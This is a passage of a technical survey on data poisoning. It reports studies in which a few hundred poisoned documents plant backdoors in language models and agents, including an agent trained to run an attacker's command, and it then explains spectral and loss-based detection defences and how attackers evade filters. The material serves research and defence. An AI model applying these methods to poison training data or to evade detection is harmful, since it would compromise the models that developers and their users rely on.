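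To measure success, Souly and colleagues used *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are the tokens of the text, and $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, the same as for a random choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The team had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

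With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed at every size with only 100.

The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training data this was at 20 tokens per parameter. The last column shows how many poisoned documents the attacker would have needed to match the smallest model's share.

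| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The 250 documents worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models. They should have had far less effect on the largest if success depended on their share of the training data.

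However, three poison counts are too few to locate the threshold precisely. The final results would have been the same if the threshold had risen from 110 documents for the smallest model to 240 for the largest. Measurements taken during training give a more precise picture, because a model halfway through its data has seen about half of the poison. In the runs with 500 documents, the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents at every model size, and the differences between sizes were no larger than those between random seeds. In the runs with 250 documents, the results for different sizes matched less closely.

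The main comparison also increases model size and the amount of clean data together. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution of the poison by the extra clean data. The runs with half and double the data separate the two effects, but only for the two smallest model sizes and over a fourfold range of data. Whether this offset occurred makes no difference to an attacker as long as developers keep increasing model size and data together.

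### Examples and gradient steps

Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the planted response. But this does not explain how 250 documents among hundreds of millions can have a lasting effect. To study this with less compute, Souly and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and planted a different behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger.

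Training adjusts the weights once per batch of examples, in what is called a gradient step. The team varied how often batches contained poisoned examples and what share of those batches was poisoned, so the overall poison fraction ranged from 0.1% to 5%. Whatever the fraction, the attack had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples.

The main exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when they filled a larger part of each poisoned batch. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data before it learns the behaviour. A hundred poisoned examples produce a hundred such steps if each is in a separate batch, but only one if they are all in the same batch.

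This would explain why dataset size matters so little. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. With batches of that size, training on 260 billion tokens takes about 124,000 steps, and 250 documents at random positions would almost all fall into different batches. Training on 12 billion tokens takes about 5,700 steps, but even then only about five pairs of poisoned documents would share a batch. The smallest and largest models would therefore both see poison in nearly 250 steps.

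The number of steps cannot be the whole explanation, however. In another test, the team took three saved copies of Pythia, from about a quarter, half and nearly all of the way through pretraining, and trained them on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. The backdoor was already strong after four steps, which used about 4,100 examples. It seems that a model can learn the behaviour from a few steps with many poisoned examples each or from many steps with a few each, and that the second way needs fewer examples in total. The three copies learned the backdoor equally fast, so the clean data they had already seen did not protect them.

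### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The poison count again largely determined the success rate, while the total training set ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They summarised the results with a fitted formula, in which $n$ is the size of the training set and $\beta$ is the poison count:

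$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

According to this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 34 when $n$ is 100,000. The team warns that other formulas can behave similarly over the range tested, so this one may not be reliable for much larger datasets.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, through the company's public service gave a similar result. The attack to make it switch to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each gradient step moves the weights, mattered much more than dataset size. With 1,000 examples in total, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

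*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) suggests that the number of poisoned examples does not always determine by itself whether an attack works. In its fine-tuning experiments, poison taught Qwen3-8B, a newer open model from Alibaba, to reply in German in a particular situation. With 100,000 clean examples and 128 examples per batch, the behaviour disappeared when the number of poisoned examples fell from 500 to 400. At 500, adding clean data lowered the success rate once a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average. At 1,500, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples, where a batch contained only 0.48 poisoned examples on average. An attack can therefore work with less than one poisoned example per batch. Dilution seems to matter mainly when the attacker is already close to the minimum number of poisoned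 examples.

### A harder behaviour and an easier one

Producing gibberish or German is a simple behaviour to teach a model. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied a more complex backdoor in an agent, a language model that acts by sending commands to other software. Once the date in the agent's instructions reached a chosen year, the backdoor made it add a harmful command to the one the user needed. In this study, the attacker publishes the model and controls all of its fine-tuning, so he doesn't need to keep the poison fraction small.

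Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it appeared on at least 90% of triggered prompts. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary between failure and success, the outcome depended on the random seed. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in seed had success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, so a developer could not have told from the loss which runs had worked.

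The team concludes that the count matters and the fraction does not, but this experiment is weaker evidence for that than the pretraining runs. Clean data varied only fourfold, and the runs with more poisoned examples mostly had higher fractions too. The attack installed the backdoor in 2 of 47 runs with a poisoned fraction below 25% and in 21 of 24 runs with one above 55%. Pallakonda and colleagues point to a dip in the middle of this range, but it involves few runs and could easily be chance. The attack's failure with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, is better evidence for the team's conclusion. But training length complicates this comparison, because every run made two passes through its data, so smaller datasets also meant fewer gradient steps. At 32 examples per batch, a set of 750 poisoned and 795 clean examples gives only about 97 steps,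 against about 260 for 1,000 poisoned and 3,181 clean.

The clean examples helped the attacker by teaching the model when not to add the harmful command, since a model that misbehaves on ordinary prompts is much easier to catch. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors appeared on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones.

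At the other extreme, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones. Their attack aims to make the model mention something the attacker has chosen, such as a certain country, whenever a user asks for a particular kind of text, such as a poem. The request itself acts as the trigger. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in 11 of the 12 open models they tested, which had 2 to 32 billion parameters.

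That figure comes from the most effective of 16 versions of the attack for each model, on the most vulnerable of three tasks. The average over all versions was 38.8% on that task, and 22.0% and 12.3% on the other two. Ten examples can be enough, but an attacker who picked a task and a message at random would fail more often than not. Model size had no clear effect. On unrelated tasks, the chosen content appeared in only about 0.5% of outputs on average.

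In the most successful attacks, the models did more than copy the poison. In one version, the model had to mention any year from a certain list, and the ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years. The trained models used 39 different years on average, 82% of which had never appeared in the poison. With famous people's names, they mostly repeated the two or three names they had seen. Memorised poison can thus teach a model a rule that applies beyond the planted examples, which makes searching for copied text less useful.

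### Why there is no single threshold

The tests gave very different numbers:

| Test | Planted behaviour | Training | Poison count and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, models trained from scratch | gibberish after a trigger | pretraining, 6 to 260 billion tokens | fails at 100, works at 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | German after a trigger | fine-tuning, one pass | 80% success at 50 to 90 |
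| *Homeopathic Learning*, Qwen3-8B | German in a particular situation | fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples | absent at 400, present at 500 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | harmful command from a certain year on | fine-tuning, two passes | none below 750, common from about 1,000 |
| Sun and colleagues, 12 models | chosen content in one kind of text | fine-tuning, six passes | 38.8% average success at 10, on the easiest task |

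Some of the spread comes from different definitions of success. Ten examples would have failed in nearly all of the poem tests by the 90% standard used for the agent.

The clean data probably explain more of it. The 1,000 clean examples in the poem tests came from other tasks, so nothing in the fine-tuning data showed the model how to write a poem without the attacker's content. In the agent experiment, the clean and poisoned examples came from the same pool of conversations, and a poisoned conversation differed from its clean version only in the date and the added command. The model had to learn that a small detail in the instructions changed the correct response. A phrase that occurs nowhere else is presumably much easier to pick out.

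Repetition also makes poison counts hard to compare without knowing the number of passes. Ten examples over six passes give the model 60 encounters with the poison, about as many as GPT-3.5-turbo needed in its single pass. This similarity may be a coincidence, since the behaviours are so different.

The fine-tuning method can matter even more. Sun and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Their attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA and 4.7% when they trained all the weights. They attribute this to LoRA concentrating the effect of the poison in fewer weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher with LoRA, and the experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo show that the learning rate alone can strongly affect the result.

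The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour under one kind of training. More generally, for a given behaviour and training method, adding clean data raises the number of poisoned examples needed very little, at least over the ranges tested.

### After pretraining

Between pretraining and release, developers train a model further to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and often use tools, and some of this training may remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not put their gibberish models through these stages. When they continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the attack's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one test, the model at first also reacted to phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected this but left most of the backdoor in place, so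 a short period of clean training can make a backdoor harder to notice.

They also simulated safety training on a small scale, using German questions with English answers. This reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero in Pythia and to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo. Such training should work unusually well because it directly opposes the planted behaviour, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would only choose these examples by luck. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning disappeared after clean training on pairs of better and worse answers.

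Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite for backdoors from pretraining. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then turned them into agents through three clean stages of further training, including training on pairs of answers and reinforcement learning on tasks. The backdoor, which made the agent run an attacker's command, survived all three stages. The largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string. So much of the planted behaviour may have survived because the clean data taught the agents to use tools in general and did not contradict it.

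The measure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts works, which makes the attack look strong. If every prompt had the same chance of success on each attempt, a chance of 8% would be enough to produce the reported 92.7%. The measure is still reasonable for a tool with many users, since the attacker needs the attack to work on only one of them.

A poison fraction of 0.1% is also far more than 250 documents. It is about 500,000 at the document length Hu and colleagues used. They tried smaller amounts with the rare trigger and the largest model. With 2,500 poisoned documents, totalling about 500,000 tokens, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of triggered prompts and never without the trigger. This is only slightly more poisoned text than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, and a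 run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so the exact value means little. But the result suggests that a harmful action that has to survive further training takes much more poison than gibberish does.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a related criticism of the original experiment, that producing gibberish is not stealing data and that a model with 13 billion parameters is much smaller than the leading ones. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a complex data-stealing routine in a leading model. Larger models may well be easier to poison, though. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, where every model trained on the same amount of text, the success rate with the natural trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% and then 92.7%. It is unknown whether this continues beyond 4 billion parameters.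 The agent's command was a fixed string, so it is also unknown whether an attacker could plant behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as subtle flaws tailored to each program that a coding agent edits.

### Searching 260 million documents

A developer could try to remove the poison before training. Suppose that the average document in the corpus has 1,000 tokens, so that 260 billion tokens make 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A filter catches all 250 and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, which is better than many of the detectors described so far. It also flags 260,000 clean documents:

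$$\frac{250}{250 + 260{,}000} \approx 0.00096$$

Only about one flagged document in a thousand is poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take more than 4,300 hours, or over two years of full-time work. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

Discarding everything the filter flags would cost only a thousandth of the corpus, which seems a reasonable price. The weak point of this plan is the poison that the filter misses. Since the gibberish attack failed with 100 documents, a filter that catches 60% of 250 would be enough to stop it. But an attacker who expects such a filter can plant more:

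| Poisoned documents planted | Share the filter must catch to leave 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |

Even 25,000 documents would be less than 0.01% of the corpus. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters must catch almost every poisoned document. They consider it more practical to defend against poisoning by checking an agent's actions before it carries them out.

Realistic poison is also harder to catch than the gibberish used in this test. Gibberish has unusually high perplexity, although so does plenty of other garbled text on the web, while poison that teaches a harmful action can be ordinary prose. A developer can avoid searching the corpus by scanning the finished model, where the size of the corpus no longer matters. Alternatively, the developer can make the search easier by looking for groups of documents that resemble one another, in their text or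 in the model's learned features.

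## Finding poison as outliers in learned features

The poisoned examples in a backdoor attack all train the network to give the same response to the same trigger, so they should resemble one another in its learned features. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a detection method that requires neither a clean reference set nor knowledge of the trigger. The defender trains a network on the suspect data so that it learns the backdoor, then uses its features to find the poisoned examples.

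### The spectral signature

Suppose an attacker has added 250 photographs of trucks to CIFAR-10, each with the same small coloured mark and the label "deer". The class also contains 5,000 genuine deer. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole contaminated dataset.
2. Take the learned features of every image labelled "deer" from one of the later layers, and subtract their average.
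3. Find the direction in feature space along which these centred features vary most.
4. Score each image by how far it lies from the average along this direction.
5. Remove the highest scorers, repeat for the other classes, and train a new network from scratch on what is left.

The score of image $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \left( (R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \right)^2$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the image's list of features, $\bar{R}$ is the class average, and $v$ is the direction of greatest variance, written as a vector of length 1.

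The defender must supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, because the method removes 1.5 times that many examples from each class. With a limit of 500, it discards 7,500 images across the ten classes of CIFAR-10, at least 7,000 of them clean.

### Why the features show more than the images

A one-pixel mark changes one of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and the natural differences between photographs are much larger. Tran and colleagues tried the same search on the raw images and could not detect the poison.

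The mark has a much larger effect on the features. Everything else in an image of a marked truck points to the label "truck", so the mark is the network's only general clue that the label should be "deer". To fit these examples, the network has to respond to the mark strongly enough to outweigh the evidence for "truck". The memorisation that makes the attack work also makes the poisoned examples easier to find. When Tran and colleagues added marked cars to the cat class, the largest singular value of the features, which measures the spread along $v$, rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

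Their CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. The table shows six of their attacks, each with 250 poisoned images.

| Target class | Attack success rate before cleaning | Poisoned images missed, of 250 | Attack success rate after retraining | Rate for a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
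| Deer | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The better the network had learned the backdoor, the fewer poisoned images the search missed. Even the 57 poisoned images it missed in the bird class were too few to plant the backdoor again. Clean accuracy stayed between 92% and 93% throughout.

The search works better at some layers than at others. Near the output, a marked truck may look like any other deer, since most memorisation happens in the features, as Feldman and Zhang found. Tran and colleagues report results for the second-to-last block of layers, where the search removed the most poison on average.

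SAGE's feature network never trains on the suspect data, so it lacks the amplification that comes from learning the backdoor. This is presumably one reason SAGE needs confirmed poisoned examples for comparison.

### How large the group has to be

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisoned examples in a class, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the average features of the clean and poisoned examples. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which gives the variance in every direction, is then

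$$\Sigma_{\text{all}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term is the effect of the poison. Suppose the clean and the poisoned features each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and the trigger shifts the features by 4.

| Poison share of the class | Poisoned examples among 5,000 | Variance added along the shift | Total variance along the shift |
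|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 0.05 × 0.95 × 16 = 0.76 | 1.76 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.001 × 0.999 × 16 = 0.016 | 1.016 |

A variance estimated from 5,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.02, so the defender could not reliably detect an increase of 0.016 even along a known direction. But the defender has to search every direction, and some will show a high variance by chance. With 100 features and 5,000 clean examples, the highest variance in any direction is typically about 1.30. The 5% group produces a variance well above this, but the increase from the 0.1% group is too small to distinguish from chance variation.

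A standard result about random matrices says where the limit lies. With $d$ features and $n$ examples, the direction of greatest variance starts to line up with the shift only when $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|^2$ exceeds roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$. In terms of the poison count $m = \varepsilon n$, this means

$$m > \frac{\sqrt{d\,n}}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

For 100 features and a shift of 4, the minimum detectable number of poisoned examples is about 44 in a class of 5,000 and about 440 in a class of 500,000. This minimum grows with the square root of the class size, whereas the number an attacker needs hardly grows in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. In this example, 250 poisoned examples become undetectable once the class has more than about 160,000 members. That limit depends strongly on the strength of the trigger, and would rise to about 2.6 million if the network shifted the features by 8 instead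 of 4.

Tran and colleagues prove a stricter condition. If no direction has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in either group, and

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

then some threshold on the distance along $v$ separates the groups almost completely. Less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples lie beyond it, and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones fall short of it. With a variance of 1, the condition requires a shift of about 11 at a 5% share and about 77 at 0.1%, so the shift of 4 has no guarantee in either case. The condition is so demanding because it covers features with any distribution of the given variance. If the features are bell-shaped, a shift of 4 is enough at a 5% share, and removing the 375 highest scorers would catch more than nine in ten of the 250 poisoned examples.

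### Correcting for natural variation

Clean features in the example also varied equally in all directions, which real features do not. Suppose pictures of deer differ so much in pose that the clean features have a variance of 4 along some direction. The search then picks that direction instead of the poison's, whose variance is only 1.76, and removes pictures of deer in unusual poses.

Tran and colleagues tested a version of this problem by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets". The search still removed every marked car from the merged class. But in *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that the poison in real data often lies along a direction in which clean features vary relatively little. The original method then failed against most of the attacks they tried.

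One way to expose the poison is to rescale the features so that clean examples have the same variance in every direction, which is called whitening. Extra variance in any direction then points to the poison. But the defender has to estimate the clean covariance from contaminated data, and if the estimate includes the poison, whitening shrinks the poison's direction along with all the others. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves for a simplified setting that filtering after such whitening does not lower the share of poison, because the direction of greatest variance is then effectively random.

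SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate, which repeatedly discards examples that stretch the covariance more than a bell-shaped distribution would allow. In theory, this estimate needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. For 4,096 features and a 5% share, that is several billion examples, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 per class. Hayase and colleagues therefore first reduce the features to a few dozen directions, at most about a hundred. Keeping too few directions can discard the one that contains the poison, while keeping too many makes the robust estimate fail, so the method tries different numbers and keeps the one that makes the outliers most extreme.

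The poison may also be spread over several directions. SPECTRE scores the whitened features $\tilde{h}_i$ with a weighted average over all of them:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde{h}_i^\top Q\, \tilde{h}_i}{\text{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde{\Sigma} - I)}{\|\tilde{\Sigma}\| - 1}\right)$$

Here $\tilde{\Sigma}$ is the covariance of the whitened data and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\alpha = 0$ every direction counts equally, and as $\alpha$ grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction of greatest variance. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$. In one test with 500 poisoned images, this setting missed none, while using only the top direction missed 118.

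They compared the two methods on trucks labelled "deer", with a single changed pixel as the trigger:

| Poison count | Attack success rate without defence | Removed by the original method | Success rate afterwards | Removed by SPECTRE | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0% |
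| 62 | 33% | 0 | 52% | 59 | 0% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0% |

With 125 poisoned images, the original method removed only clean images, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than before. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the loss of clean data, but the removal raised the poisoned share of the class only from about 2.4% to 2.5%, so chance differences between training runs may explain much of the increase in vulnerability. With 15 poisoned images, SPECTRE missed all of them, but they were too few to plant a backdoor.

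Robust estimation contributed much of the improvement. In a separate comparison on the same attack with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE's scoring removed none of them without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. SPECTRE still needs an estimate of the poison count, but it can identify the class the attacker targeted, and it did so in every attack with a success rate above 33%.

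### When poisoned and clean features do not separate

These searches work when enough poisoned examples share a direction, clean examples vary little along it, and the defender has a good estimate of what clean features look like. No general principle guarantees any of this. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls the underlying assumption *latent separability* and notes that attackers who know about it have designed poison whose features do not separate from the clean ones. (The same paper takes the more radical view that a trigger may be a feature like any other.)

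The assumption can fail even for an ordinary attack. When Hayase and colleagues varied the mark between poisoned images, SPECTRE's success depended heavily on the classes. With 125 poisoned images, it removed 122 when trucks were labelled "deer", but none when deer were labelled "automobile" and only one when dogs were labelled "cat". In the last case, the retrained network still made the planted mistake 67% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that, for some pairs of classes, the network merges the features of clean and poisoned images at an earlier layer. A different layer might then work better, but a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot easily tell which.

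Later comparisons show that the original method's success depends heavily on the attack. In *RPP* (2026), it found 93.1% of the poison from a simple patch attack, with a false positive rate of 5.6%. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, it found 12.1% with a false positive rate of 8.5%, which is little better than picking images at random. Targeted poison like that of Geiping and colleagues is even harder to detect, so a defender has to look for other traces, such as how each example's training loss falls.

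A very large group of poisoned examples can be as hard to find as a very small one. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested the original score on CIFAR-10 at three poison fractions. The last column gives the probability that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one.

| Poison fraction, whole dataset | Poison count | Share of the target class | Ranking accuracy |
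|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 9% | 93.4% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 33% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50% | 54.5% |

The formula for the score explains the decline. The clean group's centre lies at a distance $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|$ from the class average, and the poisoned group's centre at $(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|$. When the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ is one half, both groups are equally far from the average and get the same scores. The backdoor in Tamang's test still worked 97% of the time. A second method in the same test split each class into two clusters and flagged the smaller one if it held at most 35% of the class. At the 10% fraction, it flagged nothing. This failure is less worrying than it looks, because a developer who counted the labels would notice that the attack had doubled the size of the target class.

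### Subtracting normal variation with clean examples

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a clean reference set to estimate what each suspect image's features would be if it were clean. For an image labelled "deer", SCR looks for the blend of clean deer whose features come closest to those of the image:

$$\hat{h}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

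The $h_j$ are the features of the clean deer, and SCR chooses the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ separately for each image. It then subtracts the blend to get the residual $r_i = h_i - \hat{h}_i$. A deer in an unusual pose should have a small residual if the reference set contains deer in similar poses. No blend of clean deer should reproduce the network's response to the trigger, so this response stays in the residual.

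A large residual alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because a rare but genuine deer may resemble none of the references. SCR therefore looks for a residual that many images share. In each class, it fits two clusters to the residuals, one centred at zero and the other at some shift $u$. It flags the class if $u$ is much longer than is typical for the other classes. Within a flagged class, it scores each image by its residual along $u$, $s_i = r_i \cdot u / \|u\|$, and removes those that score higher than nearly all clean references would.

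Yang and colleagues tested SCR with 30 clean references per class, which is 300 images for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. They included only attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time.

| Dataset | Attacks | Average detection rate | Average false positive rate | Lowest detection rate | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.71% | 1.96% | 98.20% | 5.94% |
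| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 99.87% | 0.43% | 99.40% | 0.98% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 99.81% | 0.23% | 98.67% | 0.56% |

After cleaning and retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1% on all three datasets. On unpoisoned data, SCR flagged no class and removed nothing. Its detection rate was lowest for a simple patch attack on CIFAR-10. Its false positive rate on every dataset was highest for TaCT, an attack whose trigger works only on images from certain classes.

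Choosing the blend separately for each image was essential. Detection on Tiny ImageNet fell to 44% when Yang and colleagues subtracted the class average instead. It fell to 25% when they scored images by the size of the residual, ignoring its direction.

The false positive rates understate the loss within a flagged class, because they appear to cover all classes, while SCR removes images only from the classes it flags. On CIFAR-100, 0.43% of the clean images is about 210, and each class has only 500. If most of those 210 belong to the attacked class, SCR removes around 40% of that class's clean images. For TaCT on Tiny ImageNet, 0.56% is about 560 images, more than a whole class, so SCR must have flagged at least one class that was not attacked in some runs. Yang and colleagues had set the threshold so that only about 1% of clean images in a flagged class should exceed it. The actual share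 is probably higher because SCR fits the direction $u$ to the suspect images, which makes their scores along it higher than those of the references.

Overall accuracy barely fell, but accuracy on the attacked class was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower than after perfect removal of the poison. The discarded images are probably those that the references represent worst, including rare ones that the network needs to memorise.

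SCR found far more poison than SPECTRE, which found an average of 86% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on each of the other two datasets, even though Yang and colleagues gave it the target class and the poison count. This comparison somewhat favours SCR. In most of the Tiny ImageNet tests, the attacker added at least 1,000 poisoned images to a class with 500 genuine ones, and a method without clean references cannot determine that the smaller group is genuine. In the CIFAR-100 test where poison made up only a tenth of the class, SPECTRE found all of it with almost no false positives.

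Poison made up at least about 9% of the target class in all of these tests, and the smallest poisoned group had 50 images, in a class of 500. The results therefore show that clean references solve the problem of natural variation for large groups, but not whether they help when only a few images in a thousand are poisoned. SCR's class screening also assumes that the attacker targets a single class, because a strong shift would no longer be unusual if the attacker poisoned many.

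### Applying the search to text

Researchers have applied spectral signatures to models of program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to each class separately, as for images. Attacks in that setting reached a 100% success rate at a 1% poisoning rate.

The text used to pretrain a language model has no such classes, so the developer would have to search the whole corpus at once or divide it some other way. With 250 poisoned documents among 260 million and a shift of 4, the poison adds about 0.000015 to the variance along its direction, while the standard error of that variance is about 0.00009, roughly six times as large. Dividing the corpus by source or topic could help a lot if the poison is concentrated in one part. If all 250 documents were in a group of 5,000, they would be as easy to find as the marked trucks in the first example.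 But if the attacker had scattered them evenly over 52,000 such groups, nearly every group would contain at most one.

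## Finding poison by how fast it is learned

A network fits some training examples within a few passes through the data and others only near the end of training. Developers can see this difference by recording each example's loss during training, and several detection methods use these records to look for poison. Some flag the examples whose loss stays high longest, on the assumption that poison is hard to fit, while others flag the examples whose loss drops first, on the assumption that poison is unusually easy to fit. Each assumption holds for some attacks.

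### Common patterns before exceptions

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after giving random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted their training sets, then declined as they fitted the random labels. The networks had learned the pattern in the correct labels before they memorised the exceptions.

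A network learns ordinary examples before a lone mislabelled one because each training step adds up the gradients of individual examples. Thousands of correctly labelled dog images have gradients that move the weights in similar directions. These gradients oppose that of a single dog image labelled "frog" until the network has features fine enough to tell that image apart from the others.

How easily a network learns an image is also fairly consistent between training runs. Arpit and colleagues trained a small network 100 times, each time from a different starting point and for a single pass through the data. With real data, the network classified many images correctly nearly every time and others wrongly nearly every time. With random data, the images differed much less in how often they were classified correctly.

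The gap between how fast a network learns patterns and how fast it learns exceptions also depends on the training method. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step, made networks fit random labels considerably more slowly but barely affected accuracy on real data. Privacy-protecting training, which limits how far one example can move the weights, should widen the gap further.

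### Training on the examples with low loss

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, use this gap to remove bad examples. They want the network that best fits some fraction $\alpha$ of the training set, where the choice of examples is part of the problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \min_{S:\,|S| = \alpha n} \; \sum_{i \in S} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

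Solving this exactly is intractable in general, even for linear regression, so they alternate between training a network and selecting the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the lowest loss. They train each new network on the selected examples, then select again from the whole training set. For deep networks, they stop the first few rounds of training early because a fully trained network has a low loss on nearly every example.

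For linear regression, they prove that this works if $\alpha$ is below the true share of clean examples and that share is large enough. Each round then at least halves the distance to the correct weights, apart from an error caused by noise in the clean data. That error may not disappear as the dataset grows.

The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10. "Systematic" means that all the mislabelled images in a class get the same wrong label, such as cars labelled as aeroplanes.

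| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Trimmed training | Training on the clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, random | 64.74% | 82.51% | 89.26% |
| 10%, random | 86.13% | 90.33% | 91.74% |
| 30%, systematic | 73.47% | 87.08% | 90.72% |
| 10%, systematic | 86.63% | 90.00% | 91.74% |

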